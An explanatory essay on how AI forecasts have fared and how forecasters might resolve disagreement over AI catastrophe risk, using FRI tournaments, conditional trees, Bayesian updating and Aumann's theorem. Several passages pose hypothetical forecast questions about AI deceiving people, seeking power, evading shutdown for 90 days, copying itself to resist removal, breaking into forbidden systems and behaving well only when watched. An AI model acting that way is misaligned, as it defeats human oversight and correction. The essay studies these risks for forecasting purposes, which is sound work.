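The programming result is less reliable than it looks because it rests on so few problems. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The FrontierMath result is harder to dismiss because that benchmark has several hundred problems.

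The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

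Mathematics is an exception to this ranking because the professionals did very badly there. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median date was about 2054. Forecasts made closer to the event weren't much better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

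Todd has a stake in the verdict. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also sits on the LEAP panel, so he was partly grading himself against his colleagues. He is open about his misses. He expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he gave a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize problem being solved by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

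That last forecast illustrates a bias in any scoring done before the deadlines. A record score can't fall, so a forecast of 75% by 2030 is already too low if AI reaches 94% in 2026. If AI had stalled at 45%, nobody could yet say the forecast was too high. Forecasts that were too slow were therefore easier to identify in October 2026 than forecasts that were too fast. The bias doesn't make the panel's forecasts in the table any more accurate, but it could make the overall pattern look more one-sided than it will in 2030.

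Some forecasts of slow change were also right. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest group expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell if the faster trend would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated the effect of steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is followed by a rise to 8%, not 6%. Many other forecasters probably made the same two mistakes. If so, the dozens of missed benchmarks mostly result from one or two shared errors.

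The superforecasters have since changed their minds. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer that asked people to rate, on a ten-level scale, how important a technology AI would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters, who in 2022 expected the slowest progress, now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

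### From underestimating progress to underestimating risk

Concerned forecasters often argue that people who were so wrong about AI's abilities are probably wrong about its dangers too. This argument has considerable merit, because an AI would need great ability to defeat humanity, and evidence that such ability is coming sooner should usually make people more worried. In a LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

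The error may also come from how superforecasters reason. They do well on most questions by asking how often similar things have happened before and by distrusting claims that this time is different. If that habit misled them about AI benchmarks, it could also be misleading them about human extinction, which has never happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023, including on MATH.

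Even a modest loss of confidence makes a large difference to a very low estimate. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% decides there is a one-in-five chance that the habit fails for AI, and would adopt the experts' 3% if it does. The new estimate is

0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 0.9%

That is more than double the old figure. It is also less than a third of the experts' figure.

The case against begins with a survey FRI gave participants after the tournament. It asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. Another version assumed explosive growth, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The table compares the answers with the same people's forecasts of extinction from AI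 without any such assumption:

| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Even when both groups assumed that AI would become very capable, the experts remained three to six times as worried as the other group, so the groups disagree about more than how capable AI will become. Only 23 experts answered, too few to reliably distinguish a threefold gap from a sixfold one, but some disagreement clearly remains.

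The same answers give a rough idea of how far the superforecasters should have moved. Someone who holds both of their medians can't have put AGI by 2070 above 22.5%, because a 22.5% chance of AGI and a 1% chance of extinction given AGI already produce the full 0.225%. If the events of 2026 raised that person's probability of AGI to 70%, their estimate of extinction should rise to at least 0.7%, about three times what it was. If they became certain of AGI, it would be 1%, still half of the experts' estimate from before those events.

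One could object that AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, because people would have less time to prepare and there would be more years before 2100 in which harm could occur. The superforecasters' 1% estimate covers both cases, so it is probably too low for AGI in 2030, but nobody asked them for a separate estimate for that case.

The remaining disagreement is about what a very capable AI would try to do and whether people could stop it, and benchmarks measure neither. The heads of AI companies had the best record in Todd's comparison, but they also know what their companies are about to release. That knowledge helps them predict next year's products but not a superintelligence's goals.

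### Does a good record on technology carry over to politics?

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them when forecasts depended almost entirely on the technology. They extrapolated straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. How society responds to AI will depend on voters, courts, company boards and relations between the United States and China. There is no such line to extrapolate for how Democrats will come to think about extinction risk, or whether job losses will set off a populist backlash.

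Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario written in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He was also close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political opinions, and an internet split into ideological versions, such as one for Christians. None of this happened on the scale he predicted, and he has said he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. *AI 2027* has also been more accurate about technology than about politics. It predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

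These are two scenarios with one author in common, and Nardo chose the examples to make a point, but other evidence is consistent with them. The AI Digest forecasters, who were nearly exact on FrontierMath, overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

If Nardo is right, concerned forecasters who have been right about capabilities deserve less trust when they say that society will fail to respond in time. Kokotajlo's mistakes about society were mostly predictions of too much disruption, which might be a reason to discount his pessimism. But forecasters can also underestimate a danger because they misjudge society. Several concerned forecasters in FRI's 2023 study lowered their risk estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention, and if they overestimated how much that attention would achieve, they lowered their estimates too far.

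Tetlock's long-range study gives a reason for caution about turning instead to superforecasters, who might seem the natural people to ask because they earned their title mainly on questions about world politics. In that study, specialist knowledge helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and nobody could have been sure beforehand where it would help.

A much larger body of evidence is more encouraging about forecasts that combine many people's views. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. In general, events across many subjects happened about as often as the platforms had forecast. But the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, so good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't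 guarantee good calibration on unusual ones.

AI forecasting systems are another test of whether skill transfers, because one system can answer any number of questions. By late 2026 the best systems matched or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that they underestimate AI progress, as humans do. FRI tested systems from about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Disputes over AI risk depend heavily on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to think AI progress isn't really an exception to normal forecasting, so the size of the problem is in dispute.

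### Longer questions in 2030

Nobody has yet shown that people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over decades. Hadshar noted in the summary of the XPT that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long periods or unprecedented events. The top fifth of participants on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of AI risk than the rest. But among the AI experts that top fifth was five people, and reciprocal scoring measures only how well people predict other people's opinions.

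The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. FRI can then check whether the forecasters who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those who were accurate over eight have distinctive views about the rest of the century.

One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median expert 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Forecasters are also partly predicting one man's opinion. LEAP has a similar weakness, because some of its questions are resolved by what its own panelists later say. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had reported the results of one such question after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

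LEAP may give a better answer before 2030. FRI plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the programming benchmark and see what else they believe. Since the panel has also forecast catastrophes, FRI could compare those forecasts directly with near-term accuracy, using many more AI questions than the XPT had. A clear relationship would be the best evidence so far for trusting one side, although it would still come from questions about AI systems that people were able to switch off.

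## How can a long-term disagreement be turned into questions with earlier answers?

According to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), forecasting tournaments on existential risk suffer from slow feedback and a lack of good near-term proxies for long-run outcomes. People can look for better proxies even though they can't shorten the wait for outcomes in 2100.

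Most attempts rely on conditional forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, but would raise it to 15% if a certain event happened by 2030, has told opponents which event to watch for and how much it should change the forecast.

### Interviewing experts about warning signs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) conducted the most systematic search for such questions so far in *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that would change that figure a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most interviewees named one event for 2030 and later ones for 2050 and 2070, though those who expected fast progress chose earlier years. Interviewees also said what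 their extinction estimate would become if each event happened.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that forks at each event into "happens" and "doesn't happen". McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a disease. If someone's chance of infection starts at 10%, learning that they have had a vaccine halves it to 5%, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

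Interviewees' ideas were usually too vague to resolve, so FRI's staff drafted several precise versions of each and looked for cases that would technically count but miss the point. Eight skeptical superforecasters rated all 75 resulting questions, spending about a minute on each. FRI relied on five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to represent the experts' side. It then asked superforecasters and 11 concerned experts for more careful forecasts on a short list, and ranked the questions by value of information, or how much the answer should change someone's view.

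The colleagues were poor judges of which questions the experts would find informative. FRI randomly picked one question from the bottom half of the list, which asked whether AI would independently buy over $1 million of goods and services a year. The actual experts found it the second most informative of the questions for 2030. Some of the best questions may therefore be among the dozens that never reached the longer survey.

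Even so, the superforecasters found the interview questions that resolve by 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The best of these interview questions was 3.6% as informative as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

Popular questions often have a clear-cut answer. One was whether an AI will pass a particular Turing test before 2030, the subject of a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. The skeptics gave this a 43% chance and the concerned experts 57%, but neither group would learn much about extinction from the result. Almost half of the questions on the two sites were about how fast AI is improving, and only 7% were about harm it might do, compared with 20% in the interview set.

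### One tree and two forecasters

A tree can show whether two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean. McCaslin and colleagues asked both groups whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would double every two years until 2030. The table treats each group's average answers as those of one imaginary forecaster.

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
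|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, forecast now | 16.8% | 0.25% |
| Chance that revenue keeps doubling | 17% | 33% |
| Extinction if it does | 20.2% | 0.63% |
| Extinction if it doesn't | 16.1% | 0.065% |

The third row comes from how much each group's estimate would rise on average, by a factor of 1.2 for the concerned and 2.5 for the skeptics. The last row follows from the others because the two branches must average out to the current forecast.

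Suppose the skeptic borrows one part of the concerned forecaster's tree at a time. With the other's 17% chance of doubling, the skeptic's estimate of extinction becomes

0.17 × 0.63% + 0.83 × 0.065% ≈ 0.16%,

which is slightly lower than before. With the other's extinction estimates on the two branches instead, it becomes

0.33 × 20.2% + 0.67 × 16.1% ≈ 17.5%.

The two disagree about revenue, with the skeptic expecting more growth, but their disagreement about extinction comes entirely from the bottom two rows. They could therefore settle a bet on revenue in 2030 without coming any closer to agreeing about extinction.

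The averages come from only five experts and seven superforecasters, and they may be inconsistent with each other. The skeptics gave an average chance of 32% that an AI would be caught deceiving people in a costly incident by 2030, and said on average that such an incident would multiply their extinction estimates by 3.2. No single person could consistently give both answers, because 0.32 × 3.2 is more than 1, which would make extinction with such an incident more likely than extinction overall. Two people who disagree would therefore do better to build the tree from their own answers.

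### Several warnings at once

FRI's 2023 study of opposing forecasters never asked what people would think if several events happened together. McCaslin and colleagues did ask seven of the skeptical superforecasters, using four of their most informative questions:

- by 2030, AI systems stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely or going online;
- by 2030, experts judge that a pathogen able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap;
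- by 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger;
- by 2050, developers have to disable an expensive AI because it seeks power.

Each superforecaster estimated the probability of each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers to these questions, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. Their average extinction estimate at the time was 0.94%. It would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four things happened. It would rise to 6.2% with both the pathogens and the million deaths, and to about 10% with all four events, still well below the concerned experts' initial estimate of 17%.

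FRI thought this task too laborious to give the experts, so nobody knows whether their estimates would have moved further away at the same time. Two of the seven superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the previous summer, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. Either the news of those months or the exercise itself could have caused these increases.

The links in these trees don't have to be causal. Another question was whether there would still be no AI by 2070 that was both generally capable and demonstrably aligned. A yes would make the experts more worried, but it would lower the superforecasters' estimates of the risk by about a fifth, probably because a world with no aligned AGI in 2070 is likely to have no AGI at all. Someone who read that link as causal would conclude that preventing aligned AGI makes people safer.

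Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public. The page closes on July 1, 2100.

### Unlikely events and counterpart credences

Among the questions for 2030, the one about AI systems restricting people's lives ranked first in both groups. The skeptics' ranking was due to one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, the event accounted for half of this forecaster's original estimate, which should fall by about half if 2030 passes without it. The other superforecasters gave the event an 18% chance on average, but it would not have changed their average estimate of extinction risk.

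The forecasters may have disagreed because they pictured different events. Under FRI's rule, the question resolves yes if AI systems freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, or limit internet access for more than 10%. A government could do that deliberately with software that works as intended, and a badly built fraud detector could do it by mistake. One forecaster may picture an AI taking power and another an administrative scandal. Splitting the question by who gave the order would show whether this caused the disagreement.

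The example also shows a drawback of asking people only for events they consider fairly likely. The skeptic would never have proposed this event under the 10% rule and saw it only because it came from someone else's interview. Opponents looking for cruxes should therefore go through each other's lists as well as their own.

A counterpart credence is the probability that one side would give if the other side turned out to be right about a crux. The forecaster's own doubts about the crux don't affect it, and the crux doesn't have to be an event with a date.

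The invented pair from earlier agree on a 90% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will arrive this century. The concerned one gives a 50% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that society would then fail to stop it. The skeptic puts those chances at 3% and 4%.

| What the skeptic grants for the sake of argument | Skeptic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.04 ≈ 0.1% |
| The other's view of society's response | 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.50 ≈ 1.4% |
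| The other's view of AI's motives | 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 1.8% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 22% |

Real answers may not match this arithmetic, and the mismatch is useful because it can reveal a belief the skeptic hadn't noticed before being asked. If the skeptic grants the point about motives and then says 6%, they must also think that an AI with such motives would be harder to stop.

FRI did something close to this for capabilities after its 2022 tournament, when it told people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. A similar survey about motives would test the part of the dispute that capability forecasts don't cover.

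Nobody can score a counterpart credence, because it describes a world the forecaster doesn't expect to see. Forecasters can also easily overstate how much they would concede, since they never expect to have to. Counterpart credences are still useful for finding which part of the dispute needs better questions.

### Grading a scenario

A scenario makes dozens of dated claims, and readers can check the early ones before the later ones come due. For each measurable prediction that *AI 2027* made about 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

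| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Their overall figure of 65% depends on how they combined the scores. Grouping the predictions by category first, as they did, gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the score is 1.04 against the curve they meant to publish and 0.66 against the erroneous one they published. They put every prediction and result in a public spreadsheet, so a reader who distrusts them for grading their own scenario can recalculate the score with different choices.

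The coding test SWE-bench Verified shows how a question can become less informative after it is written. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a leading model would score above 90% on it by the end of August 2026. Such a question resolves on time, but its answer partly reflects the test's flaws. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between fast and slow progress once the best models all score near the top. Question writers can name a replacement in advance, or measure paid work instead.

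Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grade to revise their dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimate it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade doesn't show whether a rival scenario would have been more accurate. Suppose a rival had predicted the same events at half the speed. At the February figure of 65%, *AI 2027* was too fast by a factor of 1.54 and the rival would have been too slow by a factor of 1.3, so the rival would have been closer. At the preliminary figure of 75% from July 2026, those factors become 1.33 and 1.5, so *AI 2027* would have been closer. To compare the two worldviews, someone has to write down the slower scenario with dates.

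The prediction closest to the dispute, how much AI speeds up AI research, was also the hardest to grade because the authors were comparing one estimate with another. It came out behind pace mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, allows a longer test. He reviews it year by year in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He correctly predicted that by 2023 companies would spend over $100 million on training a model and that the hype would bring in enough revenue to cover it. He expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also wrongly expected assistants to play video games with their users, and says he should have done more to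 calculate the cost.

Some of the essay's predictions can't be graded. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but says he didn't quantify his predictions enough to judge them properly. He now thinks the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, or could be negligible. One of his most precise predictions was that a post on the forum LessWrong with a score above 100 would turn out to be mostly AI-written. Neither he nor Collier could remember such a post, so the prediction probably failed, and it would have mattered little if it had come true.

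He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could seemingly benefit from treachery, that the results would be confusing, and that people would argue about them. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. The prediction was good, but being right that the evidence would be ambiguous doesn't show which interpretation of it is correct.

When asked how much the essay's success should raise trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years, but he expects it to be harder to get right because it involves more changes in technology, including new architectures and an intelligence explosion.

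### Can AI find the cruxes?

McCaslin and colleagues think the main drawback of their method is how much work it takes, and suggest that language models could do some of that work. The models would then have to identify which questions matter.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues tested whether models can predict which factual questions even their own forecasts depend on. They had a model forecast the same event many times. They counted a factual question as a crux if two of the forecasts took opposite sides on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes in advance, and compared its predictions with the cruxes they found.

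The events were 59 games in the American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each, and 15 questions from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each. For the basketball games, the input to the model that predicted the cruxes included all the scouting reports that the forecasts would use. Reber and colleagues pooled the two lists, grouped questions that the same evidence would answer, and calculated the share of groups that contained questions from both lists. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they also shuffled the labels at random and recalculated the share.

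| | Predicted and actual cruxes overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The two lists overlapped less than chance would predict, so they were about systematically different things. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier, which anyone could have looked up. Asking for more specific cruxes closed about a third of the gap for basketball. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than predicting them, but for basketball it found only 29% of the cruxes identified by comparing all nine forecasts.

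Reber and colleagues used mostly small models and events a few weeks away. They also counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mainly trivial ones. CruxBench, a separate benchmark, weighs importance by measuring how far a prediction market moves when a model's chosen crux resolves. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing the moment at random.

People may have the same blind spot, as the concerned forecasters did in 2023 when they underestimated how much new AI policies would change their views. If so, collecting full written forecasts from both camps and comparing them in pairs would work better than asking each person for their cruxes. *Why They Disagree* does something similar with public arguments. It claims to show a bystander much of what an adversarial collaboration takes months to find out about a disagreement. It agrees with FRI that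 the disagreements are mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals, but it doesn't assess whose premises are true.

### FRI's automated dashboard

AI systems can also answer the questions that people write. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* in September 2026. It publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophe from four leading models. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. FRI picks the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and reports the median of their forecasts.

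At launch, the four models' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are about two and a half to three times those given by FRI's expert panel on a similar question. The models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, but they learned from much of the same human writing, so their forecasts are not independent.

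AIRO's most useful feature for this dispute is a conditional forecast that people can follow up within six months. The models predicted that the best score on the Epoch index would be 176 on March 10, 2027. When each model assumed a higher score, which it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). If the actual score is that high, anyone can check whether the models' forecasts have risen as predicted. For a fair check, FRI would have to keep the September models running, because newer ones will probably have replaced them in the ensemble by then. The check would show whether the models' forecasts are consistent, but not whether 0.67% is close to correct.

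The factor of 1.42 also measures an association, not the effect of higher scores on risk. A high score in March might mean that companies had been racing and cutting corners, and the corner-cutting could be what raises the risk. To correct for this, Alexander describes adding each possible common cause as another condition, starting here with the racing. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI.

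FRI is having AI forecasters make predictions about the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether they can tell the two kinds of question apart. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see what that decision caused. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" that people will permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term" can serve as an example. The first step is to replace the adjectives with an event and a date:

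*By the end of 2030, will an AI system have kept running for 90 days while its developer and at least one national government were trying to shut it down?*

This is narrower than the warning. It leaves out a gradual loss of control in which nobody tries to shut anything down, and people could still regain control on day 91. But both sides can recognize it as the kind of event they disagree about. The next step is to find questions with earlier answers. The warning assumes that AI will be able to resist people, that it will act against their wishes and that people won't stop it in time, so each assumption gets a question for the end of 2027:

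- **Ability.** Will METR or the UK AI Security Institute report that a model kept a copy of itself running for seven days on computers from which testers were trying to remove it?
- **Behavior.** Will either group report that a newly released model tried to break into a forbidden system in at least one run in 100? Only runs in which neither the model's written reasoning nor a check of its internal workings shows that it suspects a test would count.
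- **Response.** Will an AI agent spend more than 48 hours inside an outside organization's systems, starting in 2027, before anyone stops it?

The ability question provides the kind of demonstration that, Rosenberg and colleagues found, persuades skeptics more than theory does. The behavior question addresses the concerned side's complaint that models behave well when there are signs that someone is watching. A "no" on the response question could mean that agents stayed out or that people caught them quickly, and either should reassure both sides.

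Both people then write down their forecasts. These are invented:

| | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: 90-day event if yes / if no | Skeptical: chance of yes | Skeptical: 90-day event if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 40% | 16% / 6% | 10% | 1.1% / 0.1% |
| Behavior | 60% | 13% / 5.5% | 25% | 0.5% / 0.1% |
| Response | 50% | 14% / 6% | 20% | 0.6% / 0.1% |

Each row averages back to the same starting forecast, 10% for the concerned person and 0.2% for the skeptic. If the questions are independent, three yeses favor the concerned person's near-term forecasts by 4 × 2.4 × 2.5, or 24 to 1, and three noes favor the skeptic's by 4.5 to 1. But one unusually capable and reckless model could produce all three yeses, so the questions are probably not independent and the real ratios would be smaller.

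Before signing, the two should test the wording on events that have already happened. For example, they could ask whether the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over counts as an outside organization's system. Any disagreement about past cases will come up again with future ones, and it is easier to settle the rule while neither knows whom it will favor. They should also name a judge they both trust and agree on what happens if METR stops publishing its tests.

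Finally, they should each give a forecast for all eight possible combinations of answers, as the superforecasters did with their sixteen. They can't calculate these forecasts by multiplying the rows, because a model that breaks into systems is more worrying if it can also survive there. If the skeptic's forecast is below 2% even when all three answers are yes, both will know in advance that no result from these questions will bring them close together. They can then look for a question about whatever the skeptic thinks would still stop the AI.

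## Why does the disagreement persist, and how should an outsider weigh it?

Suppose the two groups in FRI's 2023 study make an observation that they agree is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The concerned group starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 4. The observation doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which is 33%. The skeptics go from 0.12% to 0.24%. Both groups have followed Bayes' rule, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 33.

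| Independent observations | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.24% | 33.1 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.95% | 65.7 |
| 6 | 94% | 7.1% | 87.0 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 55% | 44.4 |
| 15 | 99.99% | 97.5% | 2.5 |

The skeptics need about ten such observations to reach 50%. The gap between the groups is widest after six, when the concerned group is nearly certain and the skeptics are at 7%. Someone judging by the size of the gap would think the debate was becoming hopeless, even though the skeptics' odds would already be 64 times their starting value.

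Reassuring evidence makes the gap look smaller than it is. Five independent observations, each half as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, would lower the concerned group's estimate to 0.8% and the skeptics' to 0.004%. The estimates would be less than one percentage point apart, but the concerned group's odds would still be 208 times the skeptics'.

Ten alarming observations are also a lot to wait for. If a serious escape attempt by an AI doubles the estimated odds of danger, it would take ten such attempts, by systems different enough for each to count as independent evidence.

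### When the same evidence drives people apart

The table depends on both groups agreeing about what each observation means, and they often don't. In FRI's study, explosive economic growth would have made Vincent much more worried and Stella much less worried.

Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that the same evidence can push two people further apart even if neither reasons badly. In one example, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks the party chose its weaker candidate and its rival chose the stronger one, so the first estimate drops to 33%. The second thinks the party chose the strongest candidate in the race, so the second estimate rises to 67%. Two people diverge like this whenever the one with the lower estimate assigns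 the evidence a likelihood ratio below 1 and the one with the higher estimate assigns it a ratio above 1.

People can even agree at first and then disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person gives a disputed claim a 10% chance of being true and another gives it 90%. Both give a 50% chance that a coin toss will match the claim, meaning heads if it is true and tails if it is false. If the coin lands heads, it matches only if the claim is true, so the first person's estimate of a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. Something similar can happen when a model behaves perfectly in a safety test, because what people learn from the result depends on whether they already thought models could recognize tests.

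### What Aumann's theorem requires

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if the two haven't shared the evidence behind them. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

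Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, they may have to exchange revised numbers several times, but the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually match.

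Knowing the other person's estimate is not enough. In another example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both estimate how likely the card is to be 1 or 4.

If the card is 1, Ann says 1/2, Bob says 1/3, and each can work out the other's answer. But Bob can't rule out card 3, and if the card were 3, Ann would not know his answer. Suppose Bob now says "1/3" aloud, which rules out card 4. If Ann had a high card, she would now know it was card 3 and answer zero. She repeats "1/2" instead, so Bob rules out card 3 and also answers 1/2.

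In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe someone's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But you can use the summary only if you know how the person turned that knowledge into a number. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof tacitly relies on this, because it must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates by the standard rule.

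The concerned and skeptical forecasters repeatedly shared their estimates with each other, so the numbers were fairly close to common knowledge, but the two groups had different priors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

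These starting points might themselves come from different information. The economist John Harsanyi argued that all rational differences in probability do, but if that were true here, enough talking should have closed the gap. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other still disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practical disputes. Aumann offered another explanation as well, that each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias, and an outsider usually can't tell which explanation is right.

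### Opinions that merge eventually

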